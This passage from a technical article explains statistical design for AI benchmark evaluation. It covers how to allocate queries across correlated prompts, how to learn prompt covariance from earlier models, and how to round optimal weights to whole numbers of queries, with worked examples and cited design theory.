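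Neyman allocation remains optimal for estimating the plain mean over a fixed list of prompts, however similar the prompts are. T matters when the evaluator fits a regression or predicts scores on prompts that received no queries.

### Why an equivalence condition still exists

For independent prompt effects, the equivalence condition relied on M being a concave function of the n_i, which followed from the diminishing value of repeats. M is still concave for every T, although a query on one prompt now affects the value of queries on others.

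The proof uses an operation called the parallel sum, which combines two matrices P and Q into (P⁻¹ + Q⁻¹)⁻¹. (For single numbers, this is the rule for the resistance of two resistors wired in parallel.) V⁻¹ is the parallel sum of T⁻¹ and diag(n_i/σ_i²). Hansen (2021), in *A note on the parallel sum*, explains a formula by Anderson and Duffin that writes a parallel sum as the solution to a minimization problem. Applied here, it says that for any vector a,

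aᵀMa = minimum over η of [ηᵀT⁻¹η + Σ (n_i/σ_i²)(f_iᵀa − η_i)²]

For each fixed η, the expression in brackets is affine in the n_i. The minimum of affine functions is concave, so aᵀMa is concave for every a. By the same argument as for independent prompt effects, log det M is concave in the n_i, so an allocation is the best overall if no small shift of queries improves it. If T has no inverse, for example because two prompts share their entire effect, we can add a small amount to its diagonal and let it shrink to zero. *Ruminations on Matrix Convexity and the Strong Subadditivity of Quantum Entropy* (2022) proves concavity for parallel sums of any number of matrices.

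To find the value of a small shift, we differentiate. Adding a small fraction of a query to prompt i lowers the i-th diagonal entry of V at the rate σ_i²/n_i². The rule for differentiating an inverse then gives

rate of change of M = (σ_i²/n_i²) h_i h_iᵀ

where h_i is the i-th column of FᵀV⁻¹. We can simplify this by defining r_i = (σ_i²/n_i)h_i. Since diag(σ_i²/n_i) = V − T, multiplying it by V⁻¹ gives I − V⁻¹T, and therefore

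r_i = f_i − FᵀV⁻¹t_i

where t_i is the i-th column of T. The rate at which log det M rises is

s_i = r_iᵀM⁻¹r_i/σ_i²

**An allocation is D-optimal exactly when s_i is equal on all queried prompts and no larger on the rest.** For c-optimality, (r_iᵀM⁻¹c)²/σ_i² replaces s_i.

This has the same form as the check for independent queries, with r_i in place of f_i. The entries of V⁻¹t_i are the best weights for predicting prompt i's effect from the errors in the prompt averages. Subtracting FᵀV⁻¹t_i therefore removes the part of prompt i's features that the prompt averages, including its own, already account for. If prompt i has received many queries, its effect can be predicted almost exactly from its own average, so r_i is close to zero and another query adds little information.

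For a prompt with no queries, the prediction uses only the queried prompts. A near-copy of a heavily queried prompt scores low because little is left after subtracting the prediction. A prompt with unremarkable features can score high if the subtraction changes them a lot.

The rate s_i describes an infinitesimal first step. For a whole first query on an unqueried prompt, det M increases by the factor

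1 + r_iᵀM⁻¹r_i/(v_i + σ_i²)

where v_i is the variance of the prompt's effect that the queried prompts leave unpredicted. Pázman, Hainy and Müller (2021), in *A convex approach to optimum design of experiments with correlated observations*, describe a search method based on this factor, which repeatedly swaps the least useful point in a design for the most useful one outside it.

Freise and colleagues prove the D-optimality condition for repeated ability tests. Their test times correspond to prompts, the items at each time correspond to queries, and a person's deviations at the different times correspond to prompt effects. They compute a number ψ_i for each time, equal to s_i/σ², and show that a design is D-optimal exactly when

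ψ_i ≤ (1/B) Σ n_jψ_j for every i

with equality wherever the design places items. Their proof also covers designs that leave out some test times, where the criterion has an edge and ordinary derivatives need extra care.

They also find cases where the correlation makes almost no difference. If there are as many parameters as test times and every pair of times has the same correlation, an equal split is D-optimal. With three times and correlations that weaken as the gap between tests grows, an equal split is not exactly optimal, but it was more than 99.5% efficient in the cases they computed.

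### Four prompts from two templates

Suppose template A has an easy prompt (difficulty −1) and a medium one (0), while template B has a medium prompt (0) and a hard one (1). The prompt effects have variance τ² = 0.18. Three-quarters of that variance, τ_T² = 0.135, is shared within a template, which is roughly the proportion Qiu found on GSM-Symbolic. The noise variance is 0.06. The evaluator has 100 queries and wants to estimate the slope of the expected score against difficulty.

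With independent prompt effects, the medium prompts would contain no information about the slope, and 50 queries would go to each of the easy and hard prompts. The shared templates change this. At that allocation, the best prediction of the effect on template A's medium prompt is 0.135/(0.18 + 0.06/50) = 0.745 times the error in the easy prompt's average. The medium prompt's features are (1, 0) and the easy prompt's are (1, −1), so

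r = (1, 0) − 0.745 × (1, −1) = (0.255, 0.745)

The slope component has risen from 0 to 0.745, and the medium prompt fails the check for unqueried prompts by a wide margin. Answers to the medium prompt help the evaluator correct the score on the easy prompt, because they show whether template A is harder than its difficulty rating suggests.

| Queries on easy, medium A, medium B, hard | Standard error of slope, shared templates | Standard error of slope, independent effects |
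|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | 30.1 points | 30.1 points |
| 49, 1, 1, 49 | 22.9 points | 30.1 points |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20.3 points | 30.2 points |
| 29, 21, 21, 29 (best) | 20.3 points | 30.2 points |

One query on each medium prompt achieves most of the improvement, and beyond that the exact number of queries per prompt hardly matters. Equal allocation is also close to D-optimal. Its s_i are 0.00066 on the easy and hard prompts and 0.00039 on the medium ones, and the tangent bound used for independent prompt effects guarantees a D-efficiency of at least 99.3%, compared with the true value of 99.96%.

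Freise and colleagues solve a smaller problem that gives the exact split. A person takes tests at two times, the expected score at the first is known, and only the second depends on the parameter. The first test has a feature of zero, so under independence it deserves no items. It earns some as soon as

Bτ_T² > σ²

where τ_T² is the covariance between the person's two deviations. Each template in the four-prompt example is a copy of this problem with 50 queries, and 50 × 0.135 is far above 0.06. If a = Bτ²/σ² and ρ_T = τ_T²/τ², the best share for the test with the nonzero feature is (a + 1)/(a + aρ_T). Here a = 150 and ρ_T = 0.75, so 57.5% of each template's queries go to its easy or hard prompt. With an unlimited budget, the share would fall only to 57.1%.

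How the templates line up with difficulty can matter more than the allocation. Suppose there are two easy prompts (−1) and two hard ones (1), with 25 queries each. The slope then has these standard errors:

- 10.9 points if each template supplies one easy and one hard prompt
- 21.4 points if the four prompt effects are independent
- 28.2 points if one template supplies both easy prompts and the other supplies both hard ones

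In the first arrangement, the evaluator compares easy and hard versions of the same template, so the template effect cancels. In the last arrangement, the slope includes the whole difference between the templates. Sharing templates raises the standard error of the average score from 21.4 points with independent effects to 28.2 in both template arrangements. A benchmark author who wants to measure the effect of difficulty should therefore write every template at several difficulties.

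### One query per prompt

Sometimes an evaluator wants to select B prompts from a larger bank and query each only once. Statisticians have studied this problem mainly for spatial measurements, such as rainfall, where two readings at the same place and time share the same error, so a repeat adds no information. Weights can then no longer be interpreted as shares of repeated observations, as they are in classical design theory.

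Pázman and colleagues restore a usable theory by adding artificial noise, which they call virtual noise. Let C be the covariance matrix of single observations, and limit every weight to at most 1/B. The virtual noise at point i has variance

κ(1/B − w_i)/w_i

where κ is a positive constant. At the maximum weight of 1/B this is zero, so the observation counts in full. As the weight approaches zero, the noise grows without limit and the observation disappears. Weights in between make the problem continuous. They prove that any increasing, concave criterion of M, such as log det M, is concave in the weights if κ is below the smallest eigenvalue of C. (This eigenvalue is the smallest variance that any weighted sum of the observations can have when the squared weights add up to one.)

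The artificial noise has the same algebraic form as sampling noise from repeated queries. Writing n_i = Bw_i, the virtual noise variance equals κ/n_i − κ, so the total covariance matrix is

C + diag(κ/n_i − κ) = (C − κI) + diag(κ/n_i)

This is V with C − κI in place of T and κ in place of σ². If an AI model has equal noise on every prompt, one response per prompt has covariance C = T + σ²I. Setting κ = σ² then turns the virtual-noise design into this section's allocation problem, with the added constraint that no prompt gets more than one query. A weight of a quarter of the maximum corresponds to a quarter of a query, which has four times the noise variance of a whole query.

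The comparison also explains the limit on κ. When κ is below the smallest eigenvalue of C, C − κI is an invertible covariance matrix, which the concavity proof needs. Because T has no negative eigenvalues, the smallest eigenvalue of C is at least σ², so κ = σ² is at or below the limit. *Practical aspects of the virtual noise convex optimum design approach* (Hainy, Müller and Pázman, 2025) shows that κ may equal the limit.

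The cap on the weights changes the equivalence condition. A very useful prompt may already have its one query and be unable to take more, so the s_i of the queried prompts need not be equal. Pázman and colleagues instead compare the design with every possible selection of B points. In the notation used here, the design is D-optimal exactly when

sum of the B largest s_i ≤ Σ n_i s_i

Evaluators can check this by sorting the prompts by s_i. If repeats are allowed, all B queries could go to the prompt with the largest s_i, and the left side becomes B times that value, as in the uncapped condition.

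The optimum with fractional queries is an upper bound on what any selection of whole queries can achieve. In one application, Pázman and colleagues chose 36 weather-station sites from 445 municipalities in Upper Austria. The swapping method found a selection that reached 99.65% of the bound, so there was little room for improvement, while a typical random selection reached 67%. The bound can be loose for small selections, so a low percentage may reflect a loose bound rather than a poor design. In another example, they tried every possible set of four points on a grid, and the best reached only 92% of the bound.

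Hainy and colleagues connect the method to other work. They scale the virtual noise by each observation's own variance, and the information matrix then reduces to the classical one when observations are uncorrelated. They also prove that a method engineers use to choose sensor locations is a special case. For computation, they rewrite M so that zero weights cause no division by zero. The corresponding formula here is

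M = Fᵀ(I + NT)⁻¹NF, with N = diag(n_i/σ_i²)

which an evaluator can use even when most prompts have no queries.

### Ordinary least squares

Everything so far in this section assumes that the evaluator knows T and uses it to weight the data. Many evaluators would fit ordinary least squares instead, which gives every response the same weight and requires no T. But the design theory is much weaker for this estimator. Dette, Pepelyshev and Zhigljavsky (2013), in *Optimal Design for Linear Models with Correlated Observations*, write its covariance matrix as

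M⁻¹BM⁻¹

In this formula, M is Σ w_i f_i f_iᵀ and B is a matrix, not the budget. For repeated queries, B is the sum of w_i w_j V_ij f_i f_jᵀ over all pairs of prompts. The weights appear in products inside B and again in the inverses of M on both sides of B, and the result is generally not convex in the weights.

The four-prompt example shows that, with ordinary least squares, the variance of the slope is not convex in the allocation. The allocation (40, 40, 0, 20) and its mirror image (20, 0, 40, 40) each give the slope a standard error of 27.3 points, but their average (30, 20, 20, 30) gives 30.2 points. If the variance were convex, averaging two equally good designs could not increase it.

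Dette and colleagues derive a condition that every optimal design must meet. For D-optimality, the condition is d_i ≤ b_i for every prompt, with equality on the queried ones, where d_i = f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i and b_i contains the correlations. Both functions have a weighted average of m, as d_i does in the theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz. But without convexity, meeting the condition doesn't prove that a design is optimal. For the slope in the four-prompt example, the allocation 50, 0, 0, 50 meets the corresponding condition, because shifting an infinitesimal share of the queries to any prompt doesn't lower the variance. Its standard error is 30.1 points, and the lopsided allocations have smaller standard errors.

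There are two exceptions. The first is when every prompt has the same expected score, so M is 1 and the variance is Σ w_i w_j V_ij, which is convex. The second requires a special match between the features and the correlations, in which some weights w make the sum Σ_j V_ij w_j f_j equal Λf_i for every prompt i, with the same matrix Λ throughout. Dette and colleagues prove that these weights are then optimal for every linear combination of the parameters, and that even weighted least squares with its own best design can't do better. Their result treats the covariances as fixed, so it applies to repeated queries when sampling noise is negligible. In that case, the arrangement in which each template supplies one easy and one hard prompt meets the condition with equal weights, so an evaluator can use ordinary least squares without losing precision.

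At other allocations, knowing T can be valuable. For example, at the allocation 29, 21, 21, 29, the slope estimate has a standard error of 30.2 points under ordinary least squares, which gives the medium prompts no weight, and 20.3 points under generalized least squares, which uses T.

But a wrong T can make generalized least squares worse than ordinary least squares. Dette and colleagues estimate a constant mean from six points between −1 and 1, where the correlation between two points a distance t apart is exp(−λt²). The true λ is 2. These are the variances of the estimate:

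- 0.382 with weighted least squares and the correct λ
- 0.433 with ordinary least squares
- 0.528 with weighted least squares and a guess of λ = 1

The wrong guess assumes too much correlation and increases the variance by 38% compared with the correct guess. They therefore recommend using a guessed correlation to choose the design but not to weight the data, since an error in the design usually does much less damage than an error in the weights.

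In the four-prompt example, the evaluator assumes a template variance of 0.135. If the true template variance is zero and τ² is still 0.18, weighting by the assumed T raises the standard error of the slope from 30.2 to 37.5 points. The two estimators are equally precise when the true template variance is half the assumed one. So an evaluator who is unsure about the template variance should assume a value toward the low end of the plausible range.

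### Learning the covariance from earlier models

For 100 prompts, T has 5,050 distinct entries. One model provides only one draw of each prompt effect, so its results can't determine those entries without further assumptions. The evaluator can either assume a simple structure for T or use results from other models on the same prompts.

To use the template structure, an evaluator needs only two numbers, τ² and τ_T². In Qiu's tests, a pilot with 6 source questions predicted the effect of concentrating problems on ten templates with errors from −38% to +20%. With 15 or 24 source questions, the errors stayed between −12% and +16%. The standard pilot used 2,560 queries, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation of 100 problems, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate. Earlier results can make a pilot unnecessary. On SWE-bench Verified, public results from three randomly chosen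 submissions predicted the effect of using two repositories for a typical other submission, with a median error of 1%.

Pilot and evaluation questions must not come from the same original question. GSM-Symbolic, for example, has easier and harder templates based on the same original question. Qiu first split the templates separately within each difficulty level, which left about 30 original questions in both the pilot and the test data. After he fixed this, the pass@1 results hardly changed, but the overlap had made the pass@16 correction look better than it was.

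With enough earlier models, an evaluator can estimate T without assuming a structure. *ProEval* (2026) computes the sample covariance for each pair of questions from earlier models' scores on the same questions. Its error guarantee is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions. With 20 models and 100 prompts, the sample covariance matrix has rank at most 19. The new model therefore appears to have no deviation on at least 81 independent combinations of prompts, and a design based on this matrix would treat those combinations as already known.

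Grouping prompts reduces the number of entries to estimate. *BayesAME* (2026) puts prompts into one bucket if each earlier model scored the same on all of them, and assumes that the new model's abilities on two buckets are highly correlated if earlier models scored similarly on both. It can also give more weight to earlier models that resemble the new one.

These methods predict the tested model's own score on the full benchmark, so the prompt effects are part of the target. The remaining variance is then convex in the n_i, and an equivalence condition applies here too. Extra queries on prompt i reduce this variance at an initial rate equal to the squared covariance between the prompt's effect and the target, given the data so far, divided by σ_i².

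*HSPR* (2026) works out a similar covariance for benchmarks of software tasks, where the tasks in a group share an unknown success rate. If a group has U unqueried tasks and an expected success rate of p, the covariance between one task's result and the score on all N tasks is

[p(1 − p) + (U − 1) × variance of the group's rate]/N

The first term is the task's own contribution to the score, and the second is what its result reveals about the rest of the group. If p = 0.5, the rate has a variance of 0.05 and the group has 20 unqueried tasks, the terms are 0.25 and 0.95. Almost 80% of the covariance comes from the other 19 tasks, so large groups with uncertain success rates should be queried early. (The formula holds other uncertainties fixed, and the full method also lets results in one group inform predictions about others.)

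A covariance matrix learned from older models may not fit a new one. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives an approximation for pass/fail questions in which the covariance between two questions is proportional to

p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success probabilities of a model with average ability. If older models pass both questions half the time, the product is 0.0625. For a new generation that passes both 95% of the time, it is 0.0023. The covariance is then about 28 times smaller, even if the questions draw on the same abilities as before and those abilities vary just as much between models. Questions that depend on different abilities can even have a negative covariance, so a change in how abilities vary together could reverse its sign.

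*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. The reliability of these predictions depended partly on whether the data included similar models and how recent those models were. An old covariance matrix may therefore be least reliable for a model trained in a new way.

The correlation within a repository also varied widely across Qiu's submissions, from 0.007 to 0.073 in the middle 90%, so an average from earlier systems suits a typical new system but may be wrong for a particular one. Evaluators can compute the best allocation under several plausible versions of T and choose one that does reasonably well under all of them. In the four-prompt example, they could choose 25 queries on each prompt, which is nearly optimal if the templates share three-quarters of the variance, and almost as good as any other allocation for the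 slope if they share none.

The new model's own results can correct the estimate of T only if they cover enough templates. One common method resamples whole templates to calculate a margin of error without an outside estimate. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu found that this method's 95% intervals contained the true pass@1 score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

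## Rounding the weights to whole queries

Optimal weights rarely give whole numbers of queries. If 880 prompts have equal weights and the budget is 1,100 queries, each prompt's quota (its weight times the budget, Bw_i) is 1.25. Rounding every quota to the nearest whole number gives each prompt one query and leaves 220 unused. With a budget of 1,400, the quota is about 1.59, and the same rule gives each prompt two queries, which exceeds the budget by 360.

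Rounded quotas can also miss the budget when there are only a few prompts. For three prompts that the model passes 50%, 90% and 98% of the time, Neyman allocation of ten queries gives quotas of 5.32, 3.19 and 1.49. These round to 5, 3 and 1, which add up to nine. With a budget of five queries, the rounded quotas add up to six. Pukelsheim and Rieder rounded the weights of 20 published designs to three decimals, and in ten of the designs the rounded weights no longer added up to one.

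One repair is Hamilton's method, once used to apportion seats in the US House of Representatives. It rounds every quota down and gives the leftover queries to the prompts whose quotas have the largest fractional parts. This always allocates exactly B queries, but a prompt's allocation can shrink when the budget grows. With weights of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, the prompts get 4, 4 and 2 queries from a budget of ten, but 5, 5 and 1 from a budget of eleven. An evaluator who has already run the first ten will have run one query too many on the third prompt.

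### Efficient rounding

Pukelsheim and Rieder recommend another method from the theory of dividing seats, which John Quincy Adams proposed and which rounds every fraction up. They call it efficient rounding. If l prompts have positive weights, it works as follows:

1. Multiply each weight by B − l/2 and round up to the next whole number.
2. If the total is below B, add a query to the prompt with the smallest n_i/w_i, and repeat until the total is B.
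3. If the total is above B, remove a query from the prompt with the largest (n_i − 1)/w_i, and repeat until the total is B.

Rounding up adds about half a query per prompt on average, so subtracting l/2 from B first usually brings the total close to B. For the three prompts and ten queries, multiplying the weights by 8.5 gives 4.52, 2.71 and 1.27. These round up to 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, so no adjustment is needed. With this method, increasing the budget never reduces the number of queries a prompt receives.

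The method comes with a guarantee. Let ε be the smallest ratio of actual queries to quota:

ε = min n_i/(Bw_i)

When queries are independent, each one adds a fixed amount of information, so if every prompt gets at least a fraction ε of its quota, the allocation provides at least a fraction ε of the information that the exact weights would. This holds for every criterion that rises with information and doubles when the information doubles. The D-, G- and c-criteria can all be written in this form. Pukelsheim and Rieder show that no other way of rounding the same weights gives a larger ε.

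We can also bound the loss using only l and B. Suppose we multiply the weights by B − l and round up. Rounding adds less than one query per prompt, so the total stays below B, and the remaining queries can go to any prompts. Every prompt then has at least (B − l)w_i queries, so ε is at least 1 − l/B. Efficient rounding gives the largest possible ε, so it loses at most l/B of the information.

For 880 equally weighted prompts and 1,100 queries, this general guarantee is only 1 − 880/1,100 = 0.2. The multiplier is 660, so each product is 0.75, which rounds to one query per prompt. The other 220 queries go to 220 different prompts. The smallest ratio is 1/1.25, so the computed guarantee is 0.8. The general guarantee is lower because it holds for any weights, including the worst case, so an evaluator should always compute ε for the actual allocation.

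Efficiency is higher than 0.8 for most goals. If each prompt has its own parameter and all are equally noisy, the D-efficiency is 95% and the efficiency for the mean score is 91%. Only the worst-prompt criterion loses 20%, because a prompt with one query has 1.25 times the variance it would have with 1.25 queries.

For criteria that change smoothly near the optimum, the loss also falls in proportion to 1/B² as the budget B grows. Pukelsheim and Rieder calculate that when a D-optimal design puts equal weights on m points, the loss is at most 0.135(m/B)². With ten queries per point, that bound is 0.14%, compared with 10% under the general guarantee.

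Evaluators should remove negligible weights before they round. The multiplicative algorithm never reduces a weight to zero, and efficient rounding gives every positive weight at least one query. In the five-difficulty example, ten steps of the algorithm leave weights of about 0.003 on each of the prompts at ±0.5 and 0.0002 on the middle one. Efficient rounding then splits ten queries across the five prompts as 3, 1, 1, 1 and 4, with a D-efficiency of 86%. Without the three tiny weights, it gives five queries to each of the two end prompts, which is optimal.

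### The mean score needs no rounding

For the mean score over a fixed list, there is a simple way to find the best whole numbers directly. Raising a prompt's queries from n to n + 1 lowers σ_i²/n by

σ_i²/(n(n + 1))

The evaluator gives every prompt one query, then gives each remaining query to the prompt where this reduction is largest. The reduction on a prompt gets smaller with every query it receives, so choosing the largest one each time gives the largest total reduction. For the three prompts and ten queries, the result is again 5, 3 and 2.

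For survey samples, *Efficient rounding of sampling allocations* (Pukelsheim, 1997) recommends Thomas Jefferson's method, the opposite of efficient rounding. It scales the weights so that they add up to the required total once each is rounded down. In one example, 30 observations are divided among three groups of people. Jefferson's method allows either 16, 11 and 3 or 15, 12 and 3, while efficient rounding gives 15, 11 and 4. The one-at-a-time rule picks 15, 12 and 3. All three allocations have a variance within 0.7% of the unrounded optimum, so the choice hardly matters here. But Jefferson's method can round a small quota down to zero, and a mean over a fixed list needs at least one answer from every prompt.

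### Fewer queries than prompts

Efficient rounding can't be used if B is smaller than l, because it gives at least one query to each of the l prompts with positive weight. Any other rounding leaves out some of those prompts, which makes ε zero, so there is no longer a guarantee. For the mean over a fixed list, no allocation can then give an unbiased estimate without further assumptions, so the evaluator has to draw the prompts at random. For a regression, a good allocation may still exist, since answers on some prompts inform predictions about the others.

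Filová and Harman (2018), in *Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs*, list other weaknesses of efficient rounding. It can't add a prompt that had no weight, and it ignores the criterion. It can also be unclear which weights to round, since several sets may be equally optimal. Yeh and Zhou (2024), in *CVXSADes*, recount that the statistician George Box never accepted approximate designs, and that critics in the 1970s objected that rounding could change the nature of a design by dropping points with small weights.

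Exchange algorithms avoid these problems by searching among whole-number allocations. The version by the statistician Valerii Fedorov starts with any list of B queries that can estimate all the parameters. It tries moving each query to every other prompt, makes the move that improves the criterion most, and repeats until no move helps. For D-optimality with independent queries, a move from prompt i to prompt j multiplies the determinant by

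(1 + e_jj)(1 − e_ii) + e_ij², with e_ij = f_iᵀM⁻¹f_j/(σ_iσ_j)

where M is the information matrix of the current list.

Suppose four equally noisy queries have difficulties −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Moving one query from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the determinant by 1.65 × 0.65 + 0.45² = 1.275. Then moving another from −0.5 to −1 multiplies it by 1.255. There are now two queries at each end, and no further move increases the determinant. With correlated prompts, the evaluator recomputes M = FᵀV⁻¹F for each possible move but otherwise follows the same procedure.

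An exchange algorithm can stop at an allocation that no single move improves, even though a better one exists. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection*, prove that choosing the D-optimal n points from a larger set is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to find the best choice every time. Evaluators therefore run the search from several starting allocations and compare the best result with the fractional optimum, which no whole-number allocation can beat.

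The R package by Chau and colleagues does this by default. It starts from random draws based on the optimal weights or, if the budget is large enough, from an efficiently rounded design. It first moves queries only among points with positive weights, then considers all points. In one example, it allocates 20 engine tests across eight points with positive weights and reaches a D-efficiency of 0.996. Efficient rounding alone gives the same plan, since multiplying the weights by 16 and rounding up yields 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 1, 3 and 3, a total of 20. The general efficiency guarantee for this plan is 0.6, and the computed guarantee is 0.82.

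Rounding does worse when the weights are spread over many points. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, studies designs that protect against a wrong regression model by covering much of the range. He found efficient rounding "too often very unstable" for these designs, so he rounds every quota up and then removes the observations that contribute least to the criterion. *Expected Weighted D-optimal Designs for Experiments with Mixed Factors* (2025) instead rounds down and adds the remaining observations where they help most. According to *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (2025), rounding with a very small budget can even produce a design that can't estimate all the parameters. The paper's remedy is to also try the points next to each chosen point.

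When ρ is high, another option is to allow at most one query per prompt, which makes the scores independent if the prompt effects are independent. Yang and colleagues cap every weight at 1/B and compute the best weights under this cap. For D-optimality, their equivalence theorem requires a threshold s such that d_i is at least s for prompts at the cap, at most s for prompts with no weight, and equal to s for prompts in between. They then select the B prompts with the largest weights. In their tests with large datasets, the selections were at least 99.9% efficient.

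### Quantile rounding

Quantile rounding also handles weights that are spread thinly over many prompts. It places the queries at evenly spaced quantiles of the optimal design:

x_i = a((i − 1)/(B − 1)), for i = 1, …, B

Here a is the inverse distribution function of the design, so a share u of the weight lies at or below difficulty a(u). For example, the arcsine density is high near the ends of the range and low in the middle. Its inverse distribution function is a(u) = −cos(πu), which places six queries at difficulties −1, −0.81, −0.31, 0.31, 0.81 and 1. Dette and colleagues proved that this density is optimal for polynomial curves under a particular correlation structure, in which the covariance depends on the logarithm of the distance between points.

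Jerome Sacks and Donald Ylvisaker developed the approach in 1966 for measurements with correlated errors. Su and Cambanis (1994) explain in *Sampling designs for regression coefficient estimation with correlated errors* that the best n points are hard to find, so Sacks and Ylvisaker looked for a density whose quantiles become as good as the best points as n grows. Even a continuous record of the process would leave some variance. The extra variance from using only n points falls in proportion to 1/n².

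The density comes from the best estimator for the continuous record, which gives each location x a weight φ(x). Sacks and Ylvisaker recommend a density proportional to |φ(x)|^(2/3), which spreads the points more evenly than one proportional to |φ(x)| (Zhigljavsky, 2017, *Optimal designs in regression models with correlated errors*). In one of Su and Cambanis's examples, a line through the origin on the range 0 to 1, the density is proportional to x^(2/3), so five points go to 0, 0.44, 0.66, 0.84 and 1.

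The method suits correlated observations because the quantiles of a continuous density are all different points. In Sacks and Ylvisaker's model, repeating an observation at the same point adds no information, and repeated answers from an AI model add little when ρ is high. A classical design for a straight line has only two points, so its quantiles only repeat those two points.

Dette, Pepelyshev and Holland-Letz (2010), in *Optimal designs for random effect models with correlated errors*, tested quantile rounding on two drug trials, where measurements from one patient are correlated. The quantile designs were 99% and 95% as efficient as the best exact designs they found. Equally spaced measurements reached 97% in the first trial but only 41% in the second, where an injected drug left the blood quickly and the early measurements mattered most. For a quadratic curve, the optimal density was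 nearly uniform when the correlation was strong and concentrated around three points when it was weak.

Exact placement can matter much less. *A new approach to optimal designs for correlated observations* (2015) finds that equally spaced points are often almost optimal if the estimator weights the observations in the best way. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, where an evaluator can only use the difficulties in the benchmark.

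To turn quantile points into queries, the evaluator sorts the prompts by difficulty, goes through the points in order, and for each point sends one query to the nearest unused prompt. Suppose there are 100 prompts with evenly spaced difficulties and the classical two-end design has 20 queries. Ten points fall at each end, so the queries go to the ten easiest and ten hardest prompts instead of repeating one prompt at each end.

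Quantile rounding needs an ordered feature, such as difficulty, to define the point below which, say, 30% of the weight lies. Subjects like algebra, geometry and law have no such order, and a regression on several features has no single order. Prompts of similar difficulty can also belong to one template, in which case the selected prompts may still share most of their effects. An exchange algorithm with the right covariance matrix accounts for these shared effects, and the method of Yang and colleagues works with any number of features.

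### Three prompts and ten queries

Suppose the weights are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. These are roughly the Neyman weights for prompts that an AI model passes 50%, 90% and 99.9% of the time. With ten queries, the quotas are 6, 3.6 and 0.4.

Efficient rounding multiplies the weights by 8.5 to get 5.1, 3.06 and 0.34. These round up to 6, 4 and 1, which add up to one query too many. The ratio (n_i − 1)/w_i is 8.33 for each of the first two prompts, so the evaluator can remove the extra query from either.

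Quantile rounding has two common versions. The formula above includes both ends of the distribution, while the midpoint version uses the quantiles 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. The first prompt covers the range up to 0.60, which contains six of these midpoints. The second covers 0.60 to 0.96, which contains the other four.

| Method | Queries | ε | Efficiency for the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient rounding, first option | 6, 3, 1 | 0.83 | 95% |
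| Efficient rounding, second option | 5, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 94% |
| Midpoint quantiles | 6, 4, 0 | 0 | cannot estimate the mean |

Midpoint quantiles give the third prompt no queries. The version with endpoints gives the prompts 6, 3 and 1, but the third prompt gets its query only because it comes last in the order. If it were between the other two, neither version would give it any. An evaluator who needs every prompt should therefore use efficient rounding. Dropping a prompt does less harm in a regression with many prompts of similar difficulty, if their effects are not closely related.

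### Why the guarantee survives prompt effects

The same guarantee holds for correlated prompts, even though information then doesn't add up from query to query, as the argument so far assumed. The prompt averages have covariance matrix V = T + diag(σ_i²/n_i), where T contains the covariances of the prompt effects. M(n) denotes the information from the whole numbers n_i, and M(Bw) denotes the information from the exact quotas. P ≥ Q means that P − Q has no negative eigenvalues, so for information matrices, no combination of the parameters has a larger variance under P than under Q.

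**If n_i ≥ εBw_i for every prompt, with ε between 0 and 1, then M(n) ≥ εM(Bw).**

The proof has four steps:

1. Since n_i is at least εBw_i, the averaged noise σ_i²/n_i is at most 1/ε times σ_i²/(Bw_i).
2. T is a covariance matrix and 1/ε is at least 1, so T ≤ T/ε.
3. Adding the two gives V(n) ≤ V(Bw)/ε. Inverting both sides reverses the inequality, so V(n)⁻¹ ≥ εV(Bw)⁻¹.
4. Multiplying by Fᵀ on the left and F on the right gives M(n) ≥ εM(Bw).

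(V includes only the prompts with positive weights. Queries on any other prompt can only add information.)

If the weights are optimal for the correlated problem, efficient rounding therefore keeps at least a fraction ε of the best achievable information, and still loses at most a fraction l/B of it. Designs for correlated samples tend to use more prompts, which raises l and weakens the l/B guarantee.

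The actual loss is usually smaller than under independence. Step 2 allows the prompt effects to grow by a factor of 1/ε, although rounding doesn't change them. If the prompt effects are independent and the noise is equal, the evaluator can replace ε with the smallest ratio g(n_i)/g(Bw_i), where g(n) is the effective sample size of n queries on one prompt. For the 880 prompts and 1,100 queries, ρ = 0.744 raises the guarantee from 0.80 to 0.95, because the missing quarter of a query would have added little information.

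The five-difficulty example shows the same thing. At ρ = 0.744, the best quotas for 100 queries are 25.1, 17.7, 14.4, 17.7 and 25.1. Efficient rounding turns them into 25, 18, 14, 18 and 25. The general guarantee is 0.95 and ε is 0.97, but the rounded allocation loses less than 0.1% of the information.

The proof requires generalized least squares, because extra queries can make an ordinary pooled average less precise by giving more weight to the prompts that receive them. Suppose sampling noise is negligible and the ideal allocation puts ten queries on each of 100 prompts with independent effects. Putting nine queries on each of 99 prompts and 109 on the last gives an ε of 0.9 but almost doubles the variance of the pooled average.

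### Rounding the wrong weights

The guarantee compares the rounded allocation with the evaluator's starting weights. If those weights came from the theory for independent samples, they may be far from optimal for correlated samples, and accurate rounding can't correct them.

For 100 prompts with evenly spaced difficulties and a budget of 100 queries, the classical design for a straight line puts 50 queries on each of the two end prompts. These are already whole numbers, so ε is 1. But when ρ = 0.744, this design has less than 5% of the D-efficiency of one query on each prompt. The percentage would be lower with more prompts to choose from, so rounded classical weights have no general efficiency guarantee.

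Weights computed for a different budget cause a similar problem, because the optimal weights for correlated samples change with B. An evaluator who plans for 1,000 queries but can run only 100 should recompute the weights before rounding.

If the weights are only approximately optimal, the tangent bound gives their minimum D-efficiency before rounding, and ε gives the minimum fraction of that efficiency that rounding preserves. The product of the two is a lower bound on the efficiency of the final allocation. For example, if they are 99% and 97%, the final allocation is at least 96% efficient.

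### Call dependence

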